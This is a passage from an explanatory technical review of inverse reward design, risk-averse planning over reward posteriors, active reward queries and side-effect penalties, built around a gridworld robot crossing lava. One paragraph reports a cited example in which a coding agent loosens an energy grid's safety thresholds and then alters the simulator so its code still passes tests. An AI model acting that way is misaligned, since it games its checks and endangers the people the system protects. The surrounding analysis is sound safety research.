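Alice may also simply dislike risk, and prefer a certain 10 to a gamble that averages 14. Her proxy can't express this, because a linear reward only adds up features and has no term for how widely the total might vary. The preference matters more if she owns a thousand robots. Because they all serve her, they face the same true lava weight, so their losses don't average out, and there is a one-in-five chance that every robot that crosses does badly. She might well accept a lower average reward to avoid that. But planning for the minimum suits someone who would give up any gain, however large and likely, to avoid the smallest chance of a worse result. Few designers are that cautious, and Rob can't learn from the proxy how cautious Alice is.

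Optimisation itself gives a further reason for distrust. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider agents that pursue a fixed reward defined on outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an energy grid's software, and its reward depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Random behaviour would hardly ever do this much damage. A strong planner searches for plans that score highly, and a plan can score highly because of an error in the reward.

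Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a designer must communicate before such a reward is safe:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures the gap between the lowest value that counts as safe and the approximate value of optimising an arbitrary reward. If these values are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits.

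The proof assumes that learning one outcome's reward gives no information about the rewards of other outcomes or, in an extended version, of outcomes outside its cluster. The bound doesn't apply directly to Rob because his linear rewards generalise much further. Learning the weight of grass settles its value on every map. The concern about strong planners still applies, and it extends to cautious planners because the per-step minimum is itself a fixed reward function. An error in it can attract a planner just as an error in the proxy can.

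A robot can also prefer the familiar without giving bad candidates any extra weight. Lazzati and Metelli calculate the average of all the rewards that fit a demonstration, under their prior for an expert who always acts optimally. After rescaling, this average is 1 for repeating the expert's action in a state the expert visited and 0 for any other action there. In states the expert never visited, their algorithm assigns every action 1 divided by the number of actions, or 0.2 if there are five. A planner that simply maximises this average tends to stay where it can copy the expert. This can look more like habit than prudence, as when Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of every movement command in a simulated gridworld and the planner still tried to repeat the expert's commands in the cells the expert had visited.

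### When there is no safe fallback

Lavaland usually offers a route much like those in training, but on other maps every route may be new. Suppose Rob must cross either three cells of sand or two cells of pebbles, both new to him, and has the same prior for each. The pebbles should have the better worst case because there are fewer of them. But if the lowest weight in his sample happens to be −24 for pebbles and −15 for sand, the totals are −48 and −45, and he takes the sand. His choice is in effect random, because it depends on which weights were sampled. If he can also stand still for a reward of 0, he never sets out.

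Standing still can be dangerous. Suppose Rob is on a railway track, which was also absent from training. Four of his five candidate reward functions give staying there a return of −100, and the fifth gives it 0. All five give leaving a return of −1. With plain returns, the worst case is −100 for staying and −1 for leaving, so he leaves. Using his initial state as the reference point is meant to give Rob a safe default. It makes staying worth 0 by definition, while leaving is worth 99 under four candidates and −1 under the fifth. The worst case for leaving is now −1, so he stays on the track, even though staying is probably disastrous.

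The pot of gold example shows that caution can forgo a large reward when a safe fallback does exist. Suppose an unfamiliar object is worth 1,000 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01. Picking it up is worth 989.8 on average. A worst-case planner whose sample includes the −20 leaves it alone, and would do so even if the gold were worth a million. This objection is strongest against planners that use the minimum. A planner that averages over the worst 5 percent of candidates picks the object up, because most of those candidates also treat it as gold, which gives picking it up a score of 796.

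A defender can reply that Rob can probably still collect the gold tomorrow, but he can't recover from driving into lava. That is a reasonable argument for waiting if something reduces the uncertainty in the meantime. Rob's own experience may not. Picking up the gold would teach him its weight and colour, but not whether Alice wants it. Without some message from her, he would never collect it, even if she did want it.

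A planner with a heavy variance penalty can also ignore its goal, even when the goal is good under every plausible candidate reward function. Liampas describes this as "blindness to success". In the earlier example, the goal averaged 5 but scored −4 after the penalty.

Liampas also describes a more extreme version, in which the agent chooses a harmful action because its result is certain. Suppose the only alternative to that goal is an action that every candidate values at −3. Its variance is zero, so it scores −3 and the planner prefers it. A worst-case planner avoids this fault. If the candidates value the goal at between 4.4 and 5.6, the goal's worst case is 4.4, which is higher than the value of any certain harm. But a worst-case planner still becomes blind to success when a single sampled candidate assigns a low value to the goal or the only route to it.

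### Asking instead of avoiding

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to using the posterior well. On the deployment map, for example, if Rob can find out the lava weight before he sets off, he can take the detour when the weight is −20 and the short route otherwise.

| | Average return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | 14 | −4 |
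| Maximise the worst case | 10 | 10 |
| Ask, then choose | 16.8 | 10 |

Asking gives the highest average and is as safe as worst-case planning. It is worth up to 2.8 units to a robot that would otherwise maximise the average, and up to 6.8 to one that would otherwise take the detour.

Mindermann and colleagues developed active inverse reward design to choose such questions. Each question, or query, is a small set of reward functions. Alice compares the behaviour each one produces in the training environment and picks the best. The agent then updates its posterior with the usual designer model, except that the normalising constant covers only the options in the query. Since the agent chooses the options, it can ask Alice to compare two mediocre plans, as with the red-eye flights.

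The agent picks the query with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H[answer] − E( H[answer | true reward] )

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the agent's current beliefs about the true reward. The first term is high when the agent can't predict Alice's answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward, because Alice sometimes makes a mistake or has no preference.

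Suppose Rob thinks lava is equally likely to be good or bad, and offers Alice one proxy that leads across it and one that leads around it. She picks the one that suits her nine times out of ten. On a map without lava, both proxies lead to the same route, so she picks at random.

| Map shown to Alice | Uncertainty about her answer | Uncertainty if Rob knew the true reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
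| With lava | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Without lava | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Comparing every possible set of options would take too long, so Mindermann and colleagues built each query greedily, adding whichever option raised the gain most. They also tried feature queries, in which Alice sets the weights of a few features while the agent holds the others fixed.

The researchers tested the method in two domains, with a simulated designer answering 20 queries in each experiment. In flight shopping, the agent picks one of 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In Chilly World, a 10-by-10 gridworld with walls and 20 objects, the agent should get close to hot objects and keep away from cold ones. They measured regret in 100 new environments of the same type.

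Even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five questions, although large queries did better on the first question. Choosing queries for their information gain helped substantially more, and greedy search did as well as searching through 10,000 random queries. Feature queries worked well even with a single adjustable weight. The agent often recovered the true reward completely.

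When the true reward was quadratic but the agent assumed it was linear, the answers made the agent confident, but its regret stayed high. A worst-case planner using that posterior would have unjustifiably lost its caution along with its uncertainty.

These experiments don't test whether questions can replace caution on unfamiliar terrain. The new environments had the same features as the training environment, and the agent planned with the posterior mean throughout. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks. As the lava example shows, no choice between proxies helps if the map has no lava, so the agent has to change the map.

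In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot samples possible environments, estimates how much it would learn from a proxy reward written for each, and shows the designer the most informative one. The designer writes a reward that works either for that environment alone or for all those shown so far, and the process repeats.

He and Dragan used a simplified driving task in which a car merges into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. With simulated designers, their method reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Their method led to the fewest violations in new environments. Violations included collisions, leaving the road and five other faults.

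The robot often proposed environments where the current reward failed, although it was searching only for information. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash. In others, the car narrowly missed an obstacle without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for violations would not have found these environments.

This method can show Alice lava before deployment, but only if the robot can propose environments that contain it. That requires someone to have put lava into the simulator, and that person has already done much of the anticipating that Alice failed to do. If deployment differs drastically from the development environments, He and Dragan note, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

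Liampas avoids this problem by having the robot ask questions after deployment. The robot stores the environments it encounters and, once it has a full batch, asks a person about them, including any new features. This requires more answers because the person answers each query separately for every environment, so five queries about five environments take 25 answers. When Liampas tried a single answer for the whole batch, the posterior never converged to one reward.

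A robot also needs a way to decide when to stop asking for feedback. In their paper on partial identifiability, Lazzati and Metelli propose calculating the largest loss that the best available choice could incur under any remaining candidate reward function. If that loss is too large, the robot should collect more feedback, or its designers must accept a weaker guarantee.

In their example, a robot estimates how strongly a simulated Alice prefers one policy to another. The true figure is 0.39, but after six pieces of feedback the remaining candidates allow values from −0.62 to 1.02. The best estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by up to 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary candidate could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the robot can't be sure which policy Alice prefers and knows to ask again.

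On the deployment map, the short route has the smallest worst-case regret, 14. A rough answer from Alice can be enough to change that. If she says only that lava is not a good thing, this rules out the weights 5 and 10, the detour's worst-case regret falls to 6, and the detour becomes the better choice.

Marklund and colleagues also recommend that an agent ask its designer when it is uncertain about an outcome, since their result covers only rewards fixed in advance. They leave open when continual updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A car that meets an unfamiliar object at speed also has no time to ask.

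The prospect of an answer gives Rob more reason to be cautious while he waits. Each detour he takes in that time lowers his return by 4 units on average. If the lava could destroy him, crossing it also risks every later trip, including those he would make after learning what Alice wants.

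## Computational cost compared with a penalty term

Cautious planning over a reward posterior takes computing time at two stages. Rob first infers the posterior from Alice's proxy and the training map, then plans with it on each new map. The inference usually takes longer because he has to work out how he would behave under thousands of reward functions. An agent with a side-effect penalty skips the inference, but it has to compute the penalty again in every new environment.

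### The cost of inference

To judge a candidate true reward, Rob compares Alice's proxy with others she could have written, so he needs a plan in the training environment for each of them. Suppose he uses Sample-Z with N sampled proxies to judge M candidates. He plans once for Alice's proxy, once for each sampled proxy and once for each candidate, since Sample-Z also counts the behaviour that the candidate itself would produce:

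planner runs = 1 + N + M

With 1,000 sampled proxies and 5,000 candidates, this comes to only 6,001 runs because Rob stores the feature counts of the sampled proxies. If he planned for them again for every candidate, he would need 1 + M(N + 1) = 5,005,001 runs. At one second per run, storing the counts cuts the time from 58 days to an hour and 40 minutes. Rob then only has to multiply each candidate's weights by each stored list of feature counts, which is quick.

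Most of the 6,001 runs come from the term for the candidate's own behaviour. Without it, Rob would need only 1,001 runs, but his estimate of the normalising constant would be worse.

Mindermann and colleagues limited the proxies to a pool of 100 and planned for each one in advance, so they could update the probabilities of a million candidate true rewards without running the planner again. The original method was harder to scale up because, in their version of it, every candidate was also a possible proxy. A million candidates would have needed a million planner runs and a trillion products of rewards and stored behaviour, so they cut the set to 10,000 to make the exact calculation feasible.

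MaxEnt-Z replaces the sampled proxies with a sum over trajectories. A robot with four moves has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible trajectories of 20 steps, but Rob doesn't have to list them. If his moves always succeed, he can work backwards from the last step. The total for a cell with t steps left is the exponential of that cell's reward, multiplied by the sum of the totals for the four cells he could move to with t − 1 steps left. On a map of 100 cells, this takes about 8,000 additions.

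One such sweep takes about as much computation as a planner run. MaxEnt-Z therefore takes one run for Alice's proxy plus M sweeps, or 5,001 in the example, compared with 6,001 runs for Sample-Z. The difference is larger when Sample-Z needs many proxies for a good estimate. With 10,000 proxies, it would take 15,001 runs, while the total for MaxEnt-Z would still be 5,001.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has the same bottleneck. The usual sampler proposes a small random change to the weights, solves the decision problem for the new weights to see how well they explain the demonstrations, and accepts or rejects the change. Brown and colleagues discarded the first 500 draws and thinned the rest. If they kept one draw in five, a sample of 2,000 would require solving 10,500 decision problems (500 + 5 × 2,000). They acknowledge that this makes a posterior hard to obtain for complex control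 tasks.

Some kinds of evidence can be used without a planner. When a person prefers one recorded trajectory to another, the probability of that preference under a candidate reward depends only on the two trajectories' returns. Javed and colleagues inferred their posteriors from such preferences. A proxy reward does require planning, because it is evidence only about the behaviour it leads to. For a robot that learns by trial and error, each planner run would be a full training run, and 6,000 training runs are infeasible for most systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call planning the bottleneck of their method and suggest replacing the exact planner with an approximate one.

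### Planning as a linear program

Once Rob has a sample from the posterior, the per-step minimum adds almost no computation to ordinary planning. With 200 sampled rewards, four features and 3,600 cells, he needs 2.9 million multiplications to find the lowest reward for each cell, and then he solves one ordinary decision problem.

The trajectory-wide minimum requires a linear program. In a linear program, the quantity to maximise is a weighted sum of variables, and so is each side of every constraint. The main variables here are the numbers u(s, a), which count how often Rob can expect to take action a in state s. Later visits count for less, by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 for each step. The program is

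maximise z

subject to

Σₛ,ₐ u(s, a) (wᵢ · φ(s)) − cᵢ ≥ z, for every sampled candidate i

Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a), for every state s′

u(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

The first constraint keeps z at or below the plan's return under every candidate, after subtracting the reference value cᵢ. Maximizing z therefore maximizes the lowest of these adjusted returns. The second constraint sets how often Rob is in a state equal to how often he starts there, given by p₀, plus how often he arrives from other states. To turn the solution into a policy, Rob divides each u(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

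The solution can be a random plan, as in the earlier example where Rob tosses a coin to choose between a route over terrain X and one over terrain Y. If he takes the X route with probability q, the constraints are z ≤ 4 − 10q and z ≤ 10q − 6, so z is highest at q = 0.5.

CVaR needs one more variable for each candidate. Let dᵢ be the amount by which the return under candidate i falls short of the cut-off σ. For N equally likely candidates and the worst fraction α, the objective becomes

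maximise σ − (1 / αN) Σᵢ dᵢ, with dᵢ ≥ σ − returnᵢ and dᵢ ≥ 0

The table gives the size of each program for S states, A actions and N candidates, with figures for a 60-by-60 gridworld with four actions and 200 candidates. It leaves out the requirement that some variables not be negative.

| | Variables | Equations for visits | Constraints for candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known reward | SA = 14,400 | S = 3,600 | 0 |
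| Trajectory-wide minimum | SA + 1 = 14,401 | S = 3,600 | N = 200 |
| CVaR | SA + N + 1 = 14,601 | S = 3,600 | N = 200 |

Caution makes the program only slightly larger, since almost all of it describes how the robot can move. Brown and colleagues solved the BROIL program, which mixes CVaR with the mean, for a 60-by-60 gridworld in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. This excludes the time to infer the posterior, and they don't give the number of candidates. The formula in the body of their paper is the one to use in code, because the appendix version adds the shortfalls to the score instead of subtracting them. That must be a misprint, since the score would then have no upper limit.

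For comparison, they cite an older method that took two hours on a gridworld of similar size. That method applies CVaR to chance events under a single known reward, which is a harder problem because the best next move can depend on how much reward the robot has collected so far. BROIL avoids this difficulty because it averages over chance events before applying CVaR.

### Value at risk and minimax regret

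Value at risk is much harder to optimise than CVaR, even though its definition is simpler. Suppose Rob has 100 equally likely candidates and wants the plan with the highest VaR at the 5 percent level, which is the fifth-lowest return. He can find it by ignoring four candidates and maximising the lowest return over the other 96, but he doesn't know which four to ignore. There are 3,921,225 choices, each with its own linear program. With 1,000 candidates he could ignore 49, and the number of choices exceeds 10⁸⁰. A better search would skip most of them, but no known method is fast in every case. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Delage and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard.

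How hard minimax regret is to compute depends on how Rob represents his uncertainty. With a finite sample, he can plan separately for each candidate to find the best return possible under it, then use that as cᵢ in the linear program. The plan with the highest z has the smallest maximum regret. For 200 candidates, Rob solves 200 ordinary planning problems and one linear program.

The problem is harder when the candidate reward functions fill a continuous region. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) gave each state-action pair an unknown reward between two bounds. The largest regret always occurs at a corner of this region, where every reward is at one of its bounds, but a problem with only ten states and five actions per state has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a million billion.

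Regan and Boutilier start with a few of these candidates and find the best plan against them. They then search the whole region for the reward under which this plan has the most regret, add it to the list and plan again, until the search finds nothing worse. The list stays short, but each search involves a binary variable for every combination of state and action, so the exact method works only for small problems. Allowing these variables to take fractional values made the search much faster, with an average error well below 10 percent. On a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, it took less than three seconds. Maximising the lowest return took even less computation, because it required only linear programs.

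*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) also treats minimax regret as intractable in general, and tries to reduce the computation by listing the policies that are best under at least one reward. These results concern whole regions of rewards and don't make Rob's finite sample harder to handle.

The linear program above doesn't cover uncertainty about transition probabilities, because the same policy can then produce different visits under different candidates. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret over a finite set of decision processes that may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain separately for each state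 and action.

### Planning by repeated approximation

Huang and colleagues also maximise the lowest return over a continuous region of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. They prove that the problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But the exact method runs one slow optimisation procedure inside another, so they used an iterative method in their experiments instead.

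The iterative method is a repeated game between a planner and an adversary. In each round, the planner chooses the best policy for the sum of the adversary's past rewards, and the adversary chooses the worst reward for the planner's past policies. Both add some random noise to these sums. The final plan picks one of the policies at random. After T rounds with k features, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, its worst-case return falls short of the best possible by at most

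k² (6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

Halving this error bound takes four times as many rounds. On a 50-by-50 gridworld with 25 features, the method appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 3,324 seconds on a desktop computer. But the bound guarantees, with 90 percent confidence, only that the plan is within 448 units of the best, and the target in the gridworlds was worth 10. This is too loose to confirm convergence, so a designer would have to judge it by watching the results.

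This is 28 times as long as BROIL took on a somewhat larger map, but the two times are not directly comparable because Huang and colleagues' method works out which rewards fit the expert's behaviour while it runs, whereas BROIL starts from a finished sample.

A robot that moves continuously and has no model of its surroundings can't use linear programs. PG-BROIL, the trial-and-error version of BROIL, scores each recorded run under all N candidate rewards. If the rewards are linear, the robot can add up the features of a run once and multiply the totals by each list of weights. The trash-collecting task has three features, so with 20 candidates, for example, this would take 60 multiplications per run. Javed and colleagues point out that the robot doesn't need to do any extra data collection, which is often the slowest part of such learning.

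### What a side-effect penalty computes

A side-effect penalty compares what the agent has done with what would otherwise have happened. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into two parts: a baseline state, and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. Their own measure is relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

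penalty = (1/S) Σᵧ max(reach(baseline, y) − reach(current, y), 0)

Here reach(x, y) is 1 if the agent is already at y, shrinks with the number of steps it needs to get there, and is 0 if it can't get there. Finding reach(x, y) for one target y and every starting state x is itself a planning problem, with a reward only at y. An exact calculation for all S states therefore requires solving S planning problems and storing S² values.

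The exact reachability penalty needs a value for every pair of states, which means 13 million values for a robot alone on a 60-by-60 map. Because the penalty is meant to protect objects, the state has to include them too. A 10-by-10 room with a robot and three different boxes, each in its own cell, has about 94 million states and 9 × 10¹⁵ pairs. The linear programs for cautious planning would also be enormous in this room, though their size grows with the number of states rather than its square. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds. In their experiments, they approximated it by first treating all states as unreachable from each other, then updating the values whenever the agent moved. They suggest measuring reachability only for a set of representative states.

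Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a small set of auxiliary reward functions. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the highest return it could still earn under that reward after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the total change compared with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / scale(s)

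Suppose Rob has two auxiliary rewards, one for reaching the north wall and one for reaching the south wall. If he waits, he could earn 8 from the first and 6 from the second. A step north changes these values to 8.5 and 5.5, a total absolute change of 1. A step into lava that destroys him changes both to 0, a total absolute change of 14.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. With five of them, Rob must learn five extra value functions, but he can update them all from the same experience. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later thesis that includes this work, reports a proof that the values converge under Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method.

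The next table shows the number of planning problems for a map of 100 states, using the earlier example of 1,000 sampled proxies and 5,000 candidates. The count for the penalties is an upper estimate of the work, since an agent can learn several value functions together.

| Method | Before deployment | On each new map |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-Z with per-step minimum | 6,001 | 1 |
| MaxEnt-Z with per-step minimum | 5,001 | 1 |
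| Attainable utility preservation, five auxiliary rewards | 0 | 6 |
| Relative reachability, exact | 0 | 101 |

A robot that works on only a few maps needs far less computation with a penalty than with Sample-Z. Sample-Z's total computation matches that of exact relative reachability after about 60 maps and that of attainable utility preservation after about 1,200. If the maps don't change much, an agent with a penalty could probably reuse some of its values, which would raise both numbers.

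### The choice of baseline

A penalty needs a baseline for much the same reason that a worst-case planner needs a reference point, and a poor choice of either causes problems. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines, one of which was the starting state. In a gridworld where a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person, an agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because sushi can't return to its starting state once someone has eaten it.

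Another baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. With the discounted form of relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so leaving it intact counted as a deviation from the baseline.

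The baseline that worked best in tests compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. It needs a simulator to predict what happens afterwards both with and without the action, because an action such as placing a vase on a conveyor belt can have delayed effects. This baseline depends on inaction being harmless. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, which would have crashed anyway.

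### When caution becomes a penalty

Some forms of posterior caution are also penalty terms. The per-step minimum can be written as

minᵢ wᵢ · φ(s) = w̄ · φ(s) − [w̄ · φ(s) − minᵢ wᵢ · φ(s)]

where w̄ is the list of mean weights. The part in square brackets is never negative, and it is zero wherever all the candidates agree. For the five lava weights used earlier, the mean is −2 and the minimum is −20, so lava carries a penalty of 18. Dirt carries none.

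The variance gives a similar penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study the training of language models with human feedback. In this kind of training, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. They replace the single score with a distribution and apply entropic risk to it. If the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/τ) is exp(−μ/τ + σ²/2τ²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −τ gives

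score = μ − σ²/(2τ)

For a Gaussian distribution, the risk-averse score is the mean minus the variance multiplied by 1/(2τ). For other distributions this formula is an approximation, and it is poor when τ is small. The lava weights have a variance of 106. At τ = 10, the formula gives lava a score of −7.3, close to the exact entropic score of −7.9. At τ = 1 it gives −55, although the exact score is −18.4 and the worst candidate is −20. Hahami and colleagues note that, with a set of reward models, the formula can likewise give a score lower than that of any model in the set.

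Some cautious planners can't be reduced to a penalty on single states. With the trajectory-wide minimum or CVaR over whole routes, the penalty for entering a cell can depend on where Rob has already been. This matters less for language models, because the reward model usually scores a complete response.

With a penalty of this form, the planner adds little computation, and most of the work is in learning the spread of possible rewards. One approach is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Training and scoring with ten models takes about ten times as much computation as with one. With so few models, the variance estimate is still rough, with a typical relative error of √(2/(K − 1)) for K models, which is 71 percent for five and 47 percent for ten. The alternative is to train one model and infer a distribution only for its last layer. Scoring a response then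 takes one pass through the model and about d² further operations, where d is the number of features in that layer. With 4,000 features, this adds 16 million operations, which is small compared with a pass through a model with billions of weights.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, estimated the spread in scores in two ways. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave noticeably different scores to the same response. They also asked large language models to give a range of scores instead of a single score. A range from 40 to 70, treated as a uniform distribution, has a variance of 30²/12 = 75. In training, they multiplied the usual penalty for departing from the original language model by the variance of the scores, so that the new model stayed closer to the original where the scores were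 unreliable.

These estimates take much less computation than inverse reward design, but they measure something different. Models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake about a case the data never covered, and their agreement would then look like certainty. Hahami and colleagues mention such shared failures as a known weakness. Inverse reward design keeps the lava weight uncertain because no route in training depended on it. This requires a planner and a record of the training environment, which account for most of the computing time.

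### Lava, a vase and a pot of gold

No published experiment appears to compare inverse reward design directly with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation. Krakovna and colleagues discuss the difference but don't test it. Readers therefore have to infer what each method would do in a given case from what it computes.

In the first case, the terrain is new and harmful. On the deployment map, the short route over lava scores 6 units higher than the detour if Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0. A worst-case planner avoids the lava if its sample includes a sufficiently low weight for lava and its reference point doesn't make crossing the default. To apply a relative reachability penalty, suppose there are 100 safe cells and one state in which Rob is destroyed. Entering lava reduces the number of states he can reach from 101 to one, a penalty of 0.99, so he takes the detour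 if the coefficient λ is above about 6.1.

The penalty works here because lava destroys the robot. If the unfamiliar terrain were instead a hospital ward at night, the noise of the robot's wheels would wake the patients. The robot could still leave the ward and go anywhere it could have gone before, so crossing would have almost no effect on reachability. A worst-case planner would stay out of the ward because it is unfamiliar.

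A penalty term does better than risk-averse planning when the same kind of damage happened in training. Suppose there was a vase on the training map, and Alice's proxy led Rob through it, over four dirt cells, instead of around it, over six. Alice was watching the route but didn't notice the broken vase. Rob considers two weights for breaking a vase, 0 and −10, with equal prior probability. If β = 1 and half of the possible proxies lead each way, the posterior probability of −10 is only 0.0004. Rob has treated Alice's oversight as approval and will break the next vase too. A sample of 100 weights from the posterior would include −10 less than 4 percent of the time.

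Krakovna and colleagues argue that inverse reward design can't prevent side effects that the proxy already caused in training. With relative reachability, Alice's oversight doesn't matter. If the state consists of Rob's position in one of 100 cells and whether the vase is intact, breaking the vase makes half of the 200 states unreachable. The penalty is 0.5, so Rob goes round the vase if λ is above 4.

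Neither method makes good use of new terrain that turns out to be valuable. A worst-case planner avoids the gold if any sampled candidate assigns it a low enough reward. An agent with a penalty and a proxy weight of 0 for gold has no reason to seek it out, but will cross it if that is the shortest way, so it gets the benefit by chance, just as it would get the harm in the hospital ward.

| | Worst-case planning over the posterior | Penalty on lost options |
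|---|---|---|
| New terrain that destroys the robot | Avoids it | Avoids it if λ is high enough |
| New terrain where the harm leaves the robot's options intact | Avoids it | Crosses it |
| Vase that the robot also broke in training | Breaks it | Goes round it if λ is high enough |
| New terrain that is valuable | Avoids it | Crosses it if it is on the way |

A designer worried about both lava and vases could subtract a side-effect penalty from the per-step minimum. The posterior and the penalty are calculated separately, so the total computation is the sum of the two. But a robot that avoids both new things and lasting changes may do very little.

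### What the designer has to supply

Computing time is only part of the cost, since each method also asks something of the designer.

| | Worst-case planning over the posterior | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the designer | Training environment, designer model, prior | Nothing | Nothing |
| About the world | Reward features, a model of both environments | A simulator of inaction | Auxiliary rewards, a way to predict inaction |
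| Default behaviour | Reference point | Meaning of "doing nothing" | Meaning of "doing nothing" |
| Strength of caution | Prior and number of samples, or risk level | λ | λ |

The penalties need less computation, but λ is harder to set than one might expect for a single number. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each gridworld. They trained an agent for 10,000 episodes with each value, or 80,000 episodes per penalty in each gridworld. They then kept the value that scored best on a performance function that was hidden from the agent and measured what the designer really wanted. A designer who could write that function for the deployment environment wouldn't need a penalty. Tuning λ on test maps is more realistic, but the original problem remains, because the test maps may not resemble the real ones.

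*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to remove this difficulty. It lists three weaknesses of attainable utility preservation: the agent has to compute the auxiliary value functions, there is no principled way to choose λ, and the method doesn't guarantee a limit on how often things go wrong. The new method accepts any scoring function in place of the value functions and adjusts λ during deployment. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that correct a threshold based on past errors.

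A simple rule of this type could aim to keep the rate of undesirable outcomes at 5 percent. It would raise λ by 0.95 after each undesirable outcome and lower it by 0.05 after each acceptable one, so the changes cancel out when one outcome in 20 is undesirable. Somebody has to recognise each undesirable outcome when it happens. The method's guarantee also concerns the long-run rate, so it is of little use to a robot that would be destroyed the first time it drove into lava.
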